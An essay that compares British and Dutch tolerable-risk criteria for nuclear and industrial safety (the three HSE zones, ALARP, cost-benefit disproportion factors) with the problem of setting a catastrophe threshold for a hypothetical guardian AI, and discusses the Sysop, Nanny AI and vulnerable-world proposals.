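# Tolerable-risk criteria from nuclear and industrial safety as models for a guardian AI's catastrophe threshold

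## Guardian AI, catastrophe thresholds and the vocabulary of tolerable risk

A guardian AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence designed to have the authority to prevent catastrophes and do little else. A catastrophe here means an event that ends humanity or permanently wrecks civilization. Writers on the future of AI have discussed versions of a guardian AI since at least 2001, mostly because they expect some technologies to become too dangerous for ordinary governments to control.

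Any such system would need a guardian threshold, the yearly probability of catastrophe at or below which it stops adding interventions. Regulators of nuclear power stations, chemical works and other hazardous plants have worked on a smaller version of this problem for decades. To decide how much risk may remain after a company has taken its precautions (the residual risk), they set tolerable-risk criteria. These divide risks into three groups: those a society refuses, those it puts up with for the sake of a benefit, and those it can largely leave alone.

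### Proposals for a guardian

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an early version called a "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that would act as the underlying operating system of the solar system. He compared it with a scenario in which many independent superintelligences each run their own territory. If attack beats defence at the limit of technology, the first hostile superintelligence consumes everyone outside an existing superintelligence's defences, and with enough superintelligences, a hostile one eventually appears. If defence beats attack, a ruler can torture the inhabitants of a sealed territory and no outsider can intervene. A Sysop would prevent both. Yudkowsky imagined it as almost invisible. People could do what they liked with the matter they controlled, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, the attempt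 would fail. He called the scenario a personal opinion that depended on its predicted consequences, and he listed claims that would defeat it if true, including that no single entity can be trusted with power.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) sketched a more modest and more temporary system. It would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a very large number of robots. It would keep dangerous technology in check while people work out how to get safely through the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence runs far past the human level. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against rewriting its own goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or taking any action whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose. It would also have to hand over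 control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary. A journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), allows for a Nanny that holds off the singularity forever as well as one that only delays it. Both the Sysop and the Nanny do more than a pure guardian would; the Nanny's goals, for instance, include abolishing disease and scarcity.

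Goertzel assumes that nobody can halt technology, that destruction keeps getting easier, and that humans will be less and less able to keep watch. He also assumes that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays friendly while it improves itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this last premise. According to GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that a safe Nanny requires solutions to most, if not all, of the problems that a fully friendly AI poses. Goertzel thought the hard part was keeping goals stable under radical self-modification, which the Nanny would avoid. But he conceded that specifying the Nanny's goals precisely is "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and somebody would have to specify a threshold for catastrophe risk as one of those goals.

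*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the fullest account of what a guardian AI might be for, though it does not propose one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition": weak preventive policing, weak global governance, and a population with motives so varied that a few people would destroy civilization even if it greatly harmed them. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

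His remedies are far stronger policing and far stronger global governance. He imagined policing through a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour and human officers decide how to respond. He calculated that this system would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He said almost nothing about the downsides, explaining that readers already know them.

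Bostrom also set a minimum severity for the harm. He defined civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in global GDP that lasts longer than a decade. With about 8 billion people alive, the first condition means about 1.2 billion deaths. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures, and he thought a good deal less than extinction was enough. The threshold therefore depends partly on the drawbacks of the countermeasures, and safety regulators tend to reason in the same way.

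The proposals give very little guidance on when a guardian AI should stop intervening. Goertzel's list of goals includes a retirement date for the Nanny but no level of risk at which it may leave people alone. Bostrom would want policing that makes certain crimes "virtually impossible", but he doesn't attach a probability to that standard.

### Why a guardian needs a stopping level

Suppose someone builds a guardian AI and instructs it to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible. It inspects dangerous laboratories, and the probability falls from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10,000. It closes some of them, and the probability falls to 1 in 100,000. Two more steps, each cutting the probability tenfold, bring it to 1 in 10 million. The first step removed 9 chances in 10,000 and the fourth removed only 9 in 10 million, but the guardian takes the fourth as readily as the first because its instruction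 considers only whether a step lowers the probability. Since some probability always remains, the guardian always has a reason to intervene again.

In one thought experiment, Bostrom supposed that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He suggested that a government might then shut every university physics department, confiscate glass, pay informants, raid homes, and perhaps execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials. Those measures might be justified in that world, but a minimizer would take them even if the danger were a million times smaller.

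A satisficing rule, which aims at a good-enough result instead of the best one, brings the sequence to an end. Write $\hat{p}$ for the estimated yearly probability of catastrophe with all present precautions in place, and $t$ for the guardian threshold. The rule is then:

$$\text{add an intervention only while } \hat{p} > t$$

With $t$ at 1 in a million, the guardian in the example stops after its third step.

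This limits the system's goal but not the means of reaching it. While $\hat{p}$ is above $t$, the rule treats stricter checks on who can buy synthetic DNA and a permanent worldwide curfew as equally good, provided that either would lower the estimate far enough. An intervention that lowers $\hat{p}$ to a thousandth of $t$ also satisfies the rule. Goertzel's inhibition against acts that most people would oppose is a limit on means, and a guardian would need something similar in addition to its threshold. The rule is also only as good as $\hat{p}$, which the guardian would presumably estimate itself. That estimate has to include guardian-caused risk, the probability of catastrophe created by the guardian's errors, misuse or interventions.

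### Hazard, risk and tolerability

Much of the vocabulary for such thresholds comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. After a public inquiry into a proposed reactor asked for guidelines, HSE, which then also licensed nuclear sites, explained its reasoning to general readers in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992).

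A hazard is anything that can cause harm. The standard example in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own new staff, is water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that a hazard causes harm, taken together with how bad the harm would be. Where to locate the hazard is partly a matter of convenience. For a warehouse full of flammable liquid, HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) recommends starting from the storage rather than the liquid's chemistry, because people can change the storage by storing less, choosing a safer substance or storing it better. A guardian faces the same choice with an engineered virus. It could treat the virus, the laboratory or the published method as the hazard, and each choice suggests different interventions.

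For technical purposes, HSE defined risk more strictly, as the probability that a particular unwanted event will occur within a stated period or result from stated circumstances. On this definition, a figure such as "one in a million" is not a risk unless it is tied to a particular event and a stated period or set of circumstances.

Frequency is the expected number of events in a period. HSE put the worldwide frequency of chemical accidents with 100 or more deaths at about 0.25 a year, or one every four years. If such accidents occur independently and at a steady rate $f$, the probability of at least one in a given year is $1 - e^{-f}$, which is 22 per cent in this case. At a frequency as low as 1 in 10,000 a year, the difference between the two figures is too small to matter, so safety engineers often use "frequency" and "probability" interchangeably. This is harder to justify for human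 extinction, which can happen at most once. Nobody can count its frequency, so any yearly figure for it comes from a model or a judgement.

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a hazard kills one specified or typical person. The choice of person matters. HSE remarked that a national average risk of death from hang-gliding would be meaningless, because the relevant people are those who go hang-gliding. For a factory or reactor, analysts usually imagine a person who lives a certain distance from the plant or follows a certain pattern of life, then add up that person's chances of harm from every significant kind of failure.

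Societal risk is the risk of accidents that kill many people at once or harm society as a whole. HSE's ideal measure of it, which it called "detriment", was the probability of an accident multiplied by the monetary value of the harm: the deaths (with an allowance for people's extra aversion to losing many at once), the destroyed plant and land, and the shock to social and political life. HSE admitted that there were no agreed accounting conventions for this calculation, and it instead used a cruder figure, the chance per year of an accident that kills about a given number of people. If HSE could not calculate detriment for a reactor accident, it is hard to see how anyone could do so for the end of civilization.

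A limit is a level that nobody may exceed, while a goal is a level to aim for that is not itself binding. For hazards such as radiation and asbestos, British law sets a limit at an exposure that is only just tolerable and requires every employer to get as far below it as is reasonably practicable. When HSE revised its document, the legal limit for radiation workers was 50 millisieverts in a year, while the average dose at nuclear power stations was about 1. Unlike the rest of the system, the limit is absolute, and an employer must meet it even if doing so puts the firm out of business.

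The approach takes its name from the distinction between tolerable and acceptable risk. People who tolerate a risk live with it to secure some benefit, and they trust that someone is controlling it properly. They do not think it negligible, and they expect whoever controls it to keep reviewing it and to reduce it further where possible. People are prepared to take an acceptable risk "pretty well as it is", in HSE's phrase. Tolerating a risk therefore requires a benefit, which for a reactor is electricity. For a guardian AI, the benefit would be whatever people keep when it holds back, such as privacy, open research and the freedom to run their own affairs.

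### Three zones and three criteria

In its 1992 revision, HSE reduced the regulation of industrial risk to three tests. The first is whether the risk is so great, or the outcome so bad, that society must refuse it altogether. The second, which is the closest thing in the framework to a satisficing rule, is whether the risk is so small that no further precaution is necessary. The third, for risks between these two, is whether the operator has reduced the risk to the lowest level practicable, given the benefits of the activity and the cost of reducing it further.

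By 2001 the regulator, HSE, had extended the scheme from nuclear power to workplace hazards in general and drew it as a triangle that widens towards the top as risk grows. The top zone is unacceptable. An activity there has to stop, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. Risks in the middle zone are tolerable if the operator assesses them properly, reviews them periodically and keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing them until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Risks in the bottom zone are broadly acceptable, comparable to risks people treat as trivial in daily life. For a person's yearly risk of death, the lower boundary is about 1 in a million, and the upper boundary is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public.

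Even in the bottom zone, the legal duty to take any reasonably practicable precaution continues, though HSE would not usually ask for further precautions there.

A guardian with a single threshold $t$ acts above it and does nothing below it, with no middle zone. Much therefore depends on which of the two boundaries $t$ is meant to copy. If $t$ were set at the upper boundary, the guardian would stop acting at exactly the point where a British regulator demands the most effort. If $t$ were set at the lower boundary, the guardian would intervene across the whole range in which the regulator lets an operator refuse a precaution because of its cost.

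The zones are a compromise between three criteria that HSE called "pure" and found regulators using, alone or in combination. An equity-based criterion starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and usually sets a maximum risk for any individual. A utility-based criterion compares the benefit of each extra precaution with its monetary cost, sometimes deliberately favouring safety. A technology-based criterion is satisfied when the operator uses state-of-the-art controls, whatever the circumstances.

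HSE thought that equity, utility and technology criteria each work well in many circumstances but fail as universal rules. Equity limits tend to push analysts towards unrealistic worst-case scenarios, which alarms the public or wastes money. Utility calculations leave out ethical objections to particular hazards and set no upper limit on risk. Technology standards often ignore cost, and would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicines factories. The framework therefore relies mainly on equity at the top of the triangle and mainly on utility in the middle and at the bottom, with technology as a supplement throughout.

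The objections fit a guardian surprisingly well. The minimizing system is close to the technology criterion, since it applies every control it has regardless of the drawbacks. The threshold rule resembles an equity limit and has the same weakness. If the guardian bases $\hat{p}$ on worst cases, the estimate may never fall below $t$, in which case the rule never stops the guardian. The objection to utility raises a further problem, because HSE held that some consequences are too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". Human extinction is an obvious candidate, and on that view no threshold above zero would be acceptable. A regulator that takes this view can refuse to license a plant, but nobody can do the same for civilization, which will carry some risk of catastrophe whether or not anyone tolerates it.

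HSE developed the scheme for plants at fixed locations, so an analyst can work out the risk to someone who lives half a mile away. Many components fail often enough for analysts to estimate failure rates. Instruments can measure workers' radiation doses, and independent inspectors can forbid a company to restart a reactor after a periodic shutdown. For a guardian's hazards, much less of this information and oversight would be available, and perhaps none. Which features of the criteria depend on a hazard being local, repeated, measurable and supervised from outside, and which would still work without those conditions?

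## Limits on the yearly risk to any one person

The simplest tolerable-risk criterion is a limit on individual risk. HSE set its boundaries of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year mostly by comparison with risks that people in Britain were already running, rather than by calculation.

### How HSE chose the three numbers

HSE started with workers. In 1992 the riskiest ordinary jobs included offshore oil work, mining at the coal face and roofing. Gaps in the statistics made exact figures impossible, but a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 seemed to be the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced a higher risk. HSE therefore set the boundary between just tolerable and unacceptable risk at 1 in 1,000 a year.

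To put radiation workers on the same scale, HSE used an estimate that each millisievert of dose adds 5 chances in 100,000 of a fatal cancer. On that estimate, a worker who receives the present legal limit of 20 millisieverts a year runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of fatal cancer for each year of exposure. The comparison makes radiation look somewhat worse than it is, because individual risk counts all deaths equally, though a fatal cancer from radiation typically shortens life by about 15 years and a fatal accident by about 35.

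HSE reasoned that the limit for the public had to be at least ten times lower than the limit for workers. Workers know the risks of their job and have some choice about taking them, whereas people who live near a plant have no such choice, and some are especially susceptible to harm. These are good reasons for a gap, but HSE gave no argument for a factor of ten rather than five or fifty. Ten may have seemed natural because the legal dose limits of the time, 50 millisieverts a year for workers and 5 for the public, had the same ratio. The resulting limit of 1 in 10,000 matched, "as it happens", the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, at a time when traffic killed over 5,000 people a year. This comparison made the limit look reasonable, but HSE did not derive the limit from it.

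HSE based the lower boundary on the level of risk that people ignore. It judged that a yearly risk of 1 in a million, about the risk of electrocution at home, does not change anyone's ordinary behaviour, provided that the activity brings some benefit and proper precautions are in place. In 2001 HSE added a comparison with the risk of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. An extra 1 in a million raises that risk by one part in 10,000.

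Michael Barnes, the barrister who ran the public inquiry into a new reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted stricter figures. He proposed that the average risk to workers at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE was willing to use this as a check for managers but not as a standard of tolerability, because a company can change the average by changing whom it counts, for instance by including office staff or leaving out contractors. Barnes also proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for any member of the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, on the grounds that a new station could broadly achieve it.

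### Which of the limits have any effect

HSE has said that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. HSE's *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26* (2026) gives more recent rates of 8.09 deaths per 100,000 workers in agriculture, forestry and fishing (about 1 in 12,400) and 0.37 across all industries (about 1 in 270,000). The limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow 100 deaths per 100,000. Sector averages hide more dangerous jobs, but the margin is still very large.

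HSE gave two explanations. First, it had derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. Second, a hazard that dangerous usually alarms the public, and the alarm often leads to a decision before anyone needs to consult the limit. In *Risk Criteria*, the safety consultant Steve Lewis (2007) called the limits rather lenient for most facilities. By his figures, a person would have to make 116 hang-gliding flights or have 185 surgical anaesthetics in a year to face a risk of 1 in 1,000. Companies often design new oil and chemical facilities for a yearly risk to workers of between about 1 in 3,300 and 1 in 10,000.

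This is a little worrying for anyone who wants to borrow these limits for a guardian AI. If a limit rarely constrains anyone, decades of use provide little evidence that it is set at the right level.

The 1 in a million boundary has had much more effect. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses British nuclear sites, converts it into a radiation dose by assuming that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, at 5 per cent per sievert. This gives 0.02 millisieverts a year for a person outside the site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a government taskforce's report, called the 0.02 figure overly conservative. Officially the figure only marks the point at which inspectors stop pressing for further safety improvements, but according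 to the review, companies and regulators alike treat it as a target. The review also said that regulators lowered their dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although their estimates of the harm had not changed significantly.

In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers accepted that nuclear regulation had become overly cautious. They planned an expert panel on how the industry applies the tolerability framework, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the date for revised assessment principles. A guardian threshold could drift like the dose targets. If its overseers reset it every few years to the level the guardian had already reached, it would keep falling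 even though nobody had decided the old level was too dangerous.

### The person in the calculation

For someone at location $x$ near a plant, the individual risk is

$$R(x) = \sum_i f_i \, q_i(x)$$

where $f_i$ is the yearly frequency of accidents of type $i$ and $q_i(x)$ is the probability that such an accident kills a person at $x$. Suppose that a plant releases toxic gas once in 10,000 years on average, that the wind blows towards a certain house a quarter of the time, and that the gas then kills a person there in one case out of ten. This kind of accident contributes 1 in 400,000 a year to the risk at that house.

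The person at $x$ is usually hypothetical, and HSE described three for nuclear sites. One might be a child who never leaves the nearest house. Another eats the largest plausible amount of the local food that the plant's discharges affect most. The third stays at the point of highest dose throughout an accidental release, in the worst weather. An actual neighbour would almost certainly face less risk than any of them. If only the exposure of actual people counted, an employer could also keep each worker's risk low by regularly replacing its staff.

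The Netherlands sets its individual-risk limit at 1 in a million a year for homes near hazardous plants, a hundred times stricter than the British limit for the public. Dutch officials started from the death rate of children aged 10 to 14, the lowest of any age group at about 1 in 10,000 a year, and decided that no hazardous activity should add more than 1 per cent to it. They calculate the risk for a hypothetical person who stands unprotected at one spot all year.

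The gap between the two countries is smaller than it looks, because the Dutch limit mainly governs where people may build, and British planning advice uses similar figures. In 2001 HSE advised against most new housing where the hypothetical person's risk was above 10 in a million a year, and did not object where it was below 1 in a million. Even so, 1 in a million is a legal limit in the Netherlands and the point at which a British regulator stops asking for further risk reduction, so the number seems unlikely to have any special authority of its own.

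### Inferring tolerance from behaviour

HSE used the risks people already run as a guide to what they will tolerate. The American engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed a well-known earlier version of this method in 1969. He assumed that society had found a roughly satisfactory balance between the risks and benefits of established technologies by trial and error. For activities such as skiing, driving, flying and using electricity, he plotted deaths per hour of exposure against a rough money value of the benefit. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit, and that the risk they accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit.

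If HSE had counted jobs as voluntary and used Starr's factor of 1,000 instead of its own factor of ten, its public limit would have been 1 in a million, the same as the Dutch one. This is not a serious derivation, since many people take dangerous jobs because they have few alternatives, but it shows how much the limit depends on the allowance for choice, which HSE barely argued for.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues criticised Starr's approach in 1978. They asked people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents considered many current risks unacceptably high. People can live with a risk for years without thinking it justified, perhaps because they don't know how large it is, can't afford to avoid it or were never asked. Inferring acceptability from behaviour therefore tends to favour existing arrangements. The respondents would tolerate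 more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, and they held involuntary risks to a higher standard, as Starr had said. But they also wanted stricter standards for risks that were unfamiliar, poorly understood or outside their control. Dread strongly influenced how risky they thought a technology was.

The objection applies to the 1 in 1,000 limit. Roofers faced about that much risk, but this doesn't show that they thought it was fair.

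In 1992 HSE conceded that a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from one hazard does not mean the same to everyone as a 1 in 1,000 chance from another, because people's aversion and their degree of choice differ. In 2001 it gave the example of someone who would rather not travel by car or plane but may lose job opportunities by refusing to. If that person does travel by car, it is only weak evidence that they consent to the risk.

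The regulator, HSE, said in its defence that it had always meant the numbers as guidelines for use with common sense, and that the results of a risk assessment should "inform rather than dictate" decisions. Its best example is domestic gas, which killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Britain in the late 1990s, a risk already below the broadly acceptable boundary. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE left it to Parliament and the public to decide whether the country should run a major risk at all.

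This defence of the numbers is reasonable, but it makes them less important. Inspectors can act on an unfair risk that is below the boundary, and politicians can refuse one that is below the limit. A guardian that only compares $\hat{p}$ with $t$ would use the number without the judgement that HSE relied on to correct it.

### When everyone is the exposed person

Suppose that some hazard gives each of the world's 8.2 billion people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, exactly the British limit for the public. The expected number of deaths is

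$$8.2 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{-4} = 820{,}000$$

If the deaths are independent of one another, as deaths from household accidents roughly are, the actual toll will be very close to the expected 820,000, with a standard deviation of only about 900. That toll is awful, but it is smaller than the number of people who die on the world's roads each year, and the human population would go on growing. The probability that everybody dies in the same year is effectively zero, about 1 in $10^{32.8\text{ billion}}$.

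Now suppose that the deaths are perfectly correlated, so that a single event kills either everybody or nobody. There is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that this year's toll is zero and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is 8.2 billion. The expected number of deaths is still 820,000, and each person's risk is still 1 in 10,000, but the event is human extinction. The same holds at each of the three boundaries:

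| Yearly risk to each person | Expected deaths a year | Yearly probability of extinction if deaths are independent | Yearly probability of extinction if deaths are perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | effectively zero | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | effectively zero | 1 in a million |

An inspector who checks only individual risk cannot distinguish the two cases. Safety engineers know this problem on a smaller scale. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that two accidents can carry the same individual risk even if one harms a single person and the other kills more than 100. They list tightening the individual limit as more people become exposed among the common mistakes in their field, because the tolerable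 risk to one person does not depend on how many others share it. Accidents that kill many people need a separate criterion, and regulators have developed several.

Regulators sometimes use individual risk as a proxy for the risk to a whole population. HSE did this when advising on housing near chemical sites, because societal risk was so difficult to calculate. This is defensible around a chemical site because the risk usually falls with distance, so if the nearest house is safe enough, the houses behind it are safer still. With human extinction, however, everyone runs the same risk, which is the probability of the event.

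A limit on individual risk allows lesser catastrophes to be more likely. If an event would kill a random 15 per cent of humanity, the death toll in Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation, each person's risk is 0.15 times the event's probability. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would therefore allow the event a probability of 1 in 1,500 a year. HSE would consider that frequency high for a serious accident at a single industrial site, and this event would kill 1.2 billion people. A catastrophe that permanently wrecked civilization but left most people alive would hardly affect the calculation, because individual risk counts only deaths.

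The individual limit still sets a ceiling. If nobody should have to bear more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death from someone else's activity, then no activity should carry a higher yearly risk of extinction than that. This follows from the equity argument alone, whether or not extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. However, HSE's limit applies to a single plant, while $t$ covers all sources of catastrophe together. Ten independent hazards that each just met the limit would together carry a risk of almost 1 in 1,000 a year.

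### A surviving society, an exit and a familiar comparison

HSE describes these risks as imposed on the public "in the wider interest of society". A few people near a reactor bear a small extra risk so that millions can have electricity. If the reactor fails, the rest of the country can treat the injured, compensate families, prosecute the operator and tighten the rules. All of this depends on society surviving the accident, and after extinction nobody would be left to benefit or to learn from the mistake.

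Human extinction would also prevent future people from being born, a loss that calculations of individual risk leave out. HSE noted that the nuclear industry has always aimed to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people alive today. But individual risk can be calculated only for people who will exist. An analyst can calculate it for a child who will live near a waste store in 2150, but not for a child who is never born because humanity ended in 2100.

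Weighing a technology's benefits against its risks to each person can also mislead. HSE observed that electricity, which carries an individual risk of about 1 in a million a year, provides light, heat and medical equipment that save many more lives than it takes. Imagine a technology that cuts everyone's ordinary risk of death by 1 per cent, from 1 in 100 a year to 0.99 in 100, but also creates a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of extinction. It reduces each person's risk by ten times as much as it adds. Judged by individual risk alone, the technology is well worth accepting, and anyone who disagrees has to argue that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths in it. Many people believe this, but a limit on individual risk doesn't take it into account.

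HSE's figures also depend on people being able to go elsewhere. Workers can sometimes change jobs, and planners can keep houses away from a chemical works. Even where most people can't afford to move, some people live beyond the reach of the accident. Nobody can move away from a hazard that covers the whole planet. HSE set a lower limit for the public than for workers because the public has less choice, and the same reasoning would justify a limit below 1 in 10,000 for a planet-wide hazard. It doesn't show how far below, because HSE never explained why it made the public limit ten times lower.

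HSE based its numbers on familiar risks, such as dying on the roads, from electricity at home (about 40 deaths a year in Britain in HSE's time) or in a fall from a roof. Statisticians can count these deaths, and the public has lived with the risks long enough to form habits around them. Those habits don't show what risk to civilization people would tolerate, even though a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction is no more likely to kill a given person than the wiring in their house. That comparison may reassure someone who cares only about their own survival.

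Nuclear war is the closest thing to a familiar case, and humanity has run that risk since the mid-twentieth century. On Starr's approach, one could try to estimate the risk and call it tolerable because people went on living with it. Fischhoff and Slovic's objection is stronger here than for Starr's skiers and drivers, because hardly anyone chose the risk, no one can opt out of it, and nobody knows how large it is.

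## The duty to reduce risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate

Between the two British boundaries, no number defines when a company has done enough. The ALARP duty requires the company to weigh each further precaution separately. A guardian AI that followed the same rule might not need a threshold, because it would stop once the drawbacks of the next intervention were too great for what it would achieve.

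### Edwards v National Coal Board

The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case. A miner had died when part of an underground roadway fell in, and the law excused the mine's owner only if it had not been reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides secure. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner need not take the precaution after showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, with the risk insignificant in comparison. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows.

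Under this judgment the burden of proof falls on the duty holder, the person or company that creates the risk, who must show an inspector that a precaution is clearly not worth its cost. HSE, which still treats Edwards as the key case, describes "gross" as a bias towards safety that also compensates for some of the imprecision in the estimates. The bias also makes sense because the company pays for the precaution while its workers and neighbours bear much of the risk, so a company that only had to weigh cost and risk evenly would be tempted to make estimates in its own favour.

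### Good practice first, then the sum

Most companies never do Asquith's computation. HSE and the people affected by a hazard discuss how to control it, considering risk, cost and feasibility, until they agree on good practice. In the great majority of cases, an inspector then only checks whether the company follows it. However, a measure is not automatically good practice because every firm in an industry uses it, and the standard can rise when new technology makes better protection affordable.

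Good practice helps less when the work is unusual or a disaster is possible, as at petrochemical and nuclear sites. For these cases, HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* directs HSE staff to the more formal ALARP methods. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, reduces the process to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator lists the possible measures and must adopt each one that makes sense on engineering grounds, unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

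Counting deaths alone, an operator may refuse a measure only if

$$C > F \times \Delta D \times V$$

where $C$ is the cost of the measure, $\Delta D$ is the number of deaths it can be expected to avert, $V$ is the value of preventing a fatality and $F$ is the disproportion factor. A fuller calculation adds injuries and other losses to the benefits.

Under HSE's rules, $C$ is the cost of installing, running and maintaining the measure, plus any lost production, minus whatever the measure saves. If fitting it means shutting the plant, the operator should try to do the work during a planned shutdown. Whether the firm can afford the measure is irrelevant, since competitors must meet the same standard. If several options pass the test, the operator must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if a slightly less safe option is much cheaper.

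The value of preventing a fatality is the sum of what many people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a life. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* put the value at £1,336,800 in 2003, and at twice that for deaths from cancer. By 2008 the figure was about £1.65 million, and it is now roughly £2 million.

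$F$ is much less certain. HSE has never published a formula for it and says only that it should rise with the risk and reflect the possibility of many people dying at once. HSE's withdrawn guidance assumed a minimum of 1 in the tolerable zone, because anything lower would be a bias against safety, and mentioned a suggested maximum of 10. It was "still unclear" how the factor should rise between them. In the 1980s the Health and Safety Commission, then HSE's parent body, had suggested to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and between 2 and 10 for risks to the public.

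### An explosion at a chemical plant

HSE's checklist includes a worked example. A process at a chemical plant could explode, killing 20 people, permanently injuring 40, seriously injuring 100 and slightly injuring 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. How much should the owner be prepared to spend to eliminate the risk?

Over the life of the plant, the expected number of deaths is

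$$20 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 25 = 0.005$$

At the 2003 value these come to £6,684. The injuries add about £2,600, for a total benefit of about £9,300. HSE considered a factor above 10 unlikely, so the most the owner might reasonably have to spend is about £93,000. An owner using a smaller factor would have to justify it. Raising all the values in line with a $V$ of £2 million increases the benefit to about £14,000 and the ceiling to about £140,000.

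The ceiling is this low because an explosion, though it could kill 20 people, is very unlikely. If its probability were 1 in 1,000 a year, the ceiling would be £14 million. The result is therefore only as good as the estimated probability, and HSE usually expects a sensitivity analysis, in which the operator changes the assumptions and checks whether the conclusion still holds. The factor also matters a lot. With a factor of 2 instead of 10, the owner could refuse any safety measure that cost more than £28,000.

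### Does money decide, and does the duty ever end?

A common complaint about this method is that it makes people's survival depend on money. The usual reply is that someone has to make these decisions with limited resources, and that a regulator who rejects a precaution as too expensive has put a value on the lives involved, even if no one writes it down. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends wider use of explicit values, partly for consistency, with the expectation that they will increase spending on safety in some areas and curb it where the benefits don't justify the cost.

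HSE also doesn't let an operator use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. Above the upper boundary, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. I think these replies answer most of the complaint, but a company that legitimately refuses a precaution still saves money while the neighbours keep the extra risk and get no compensation.

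ALARP formally has a clear end point, despite a second complaint that it has none because some risk always remains and new technology keeps adding to what an operator could do. In HSE's example, a blast wall costing £500,000 fails the test even with a factor of 10, so the plant's owner need not build it. But the end point depends on a judgement, and an owner who does too little may face prosecution, while one who does too much only loses money.

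The third complaint, which follows from this, is that the duty encourages ever more spending because nobody gets into trouble for doing too much. Britain's *Nuclear Regulatory Review* made a similar complaint about nuclear sites, and a recent American dispute provides more evidence.

### The American case against ALARA

The American counterpart of ALARP for radiation is ALARA, "as low as is reasonably achievable". It has been part of US radiation safety since 1971, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). It applies below the legal dose limit, which is 50 millisieverts a year for workers. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and even the smallest dose adds a little risk.

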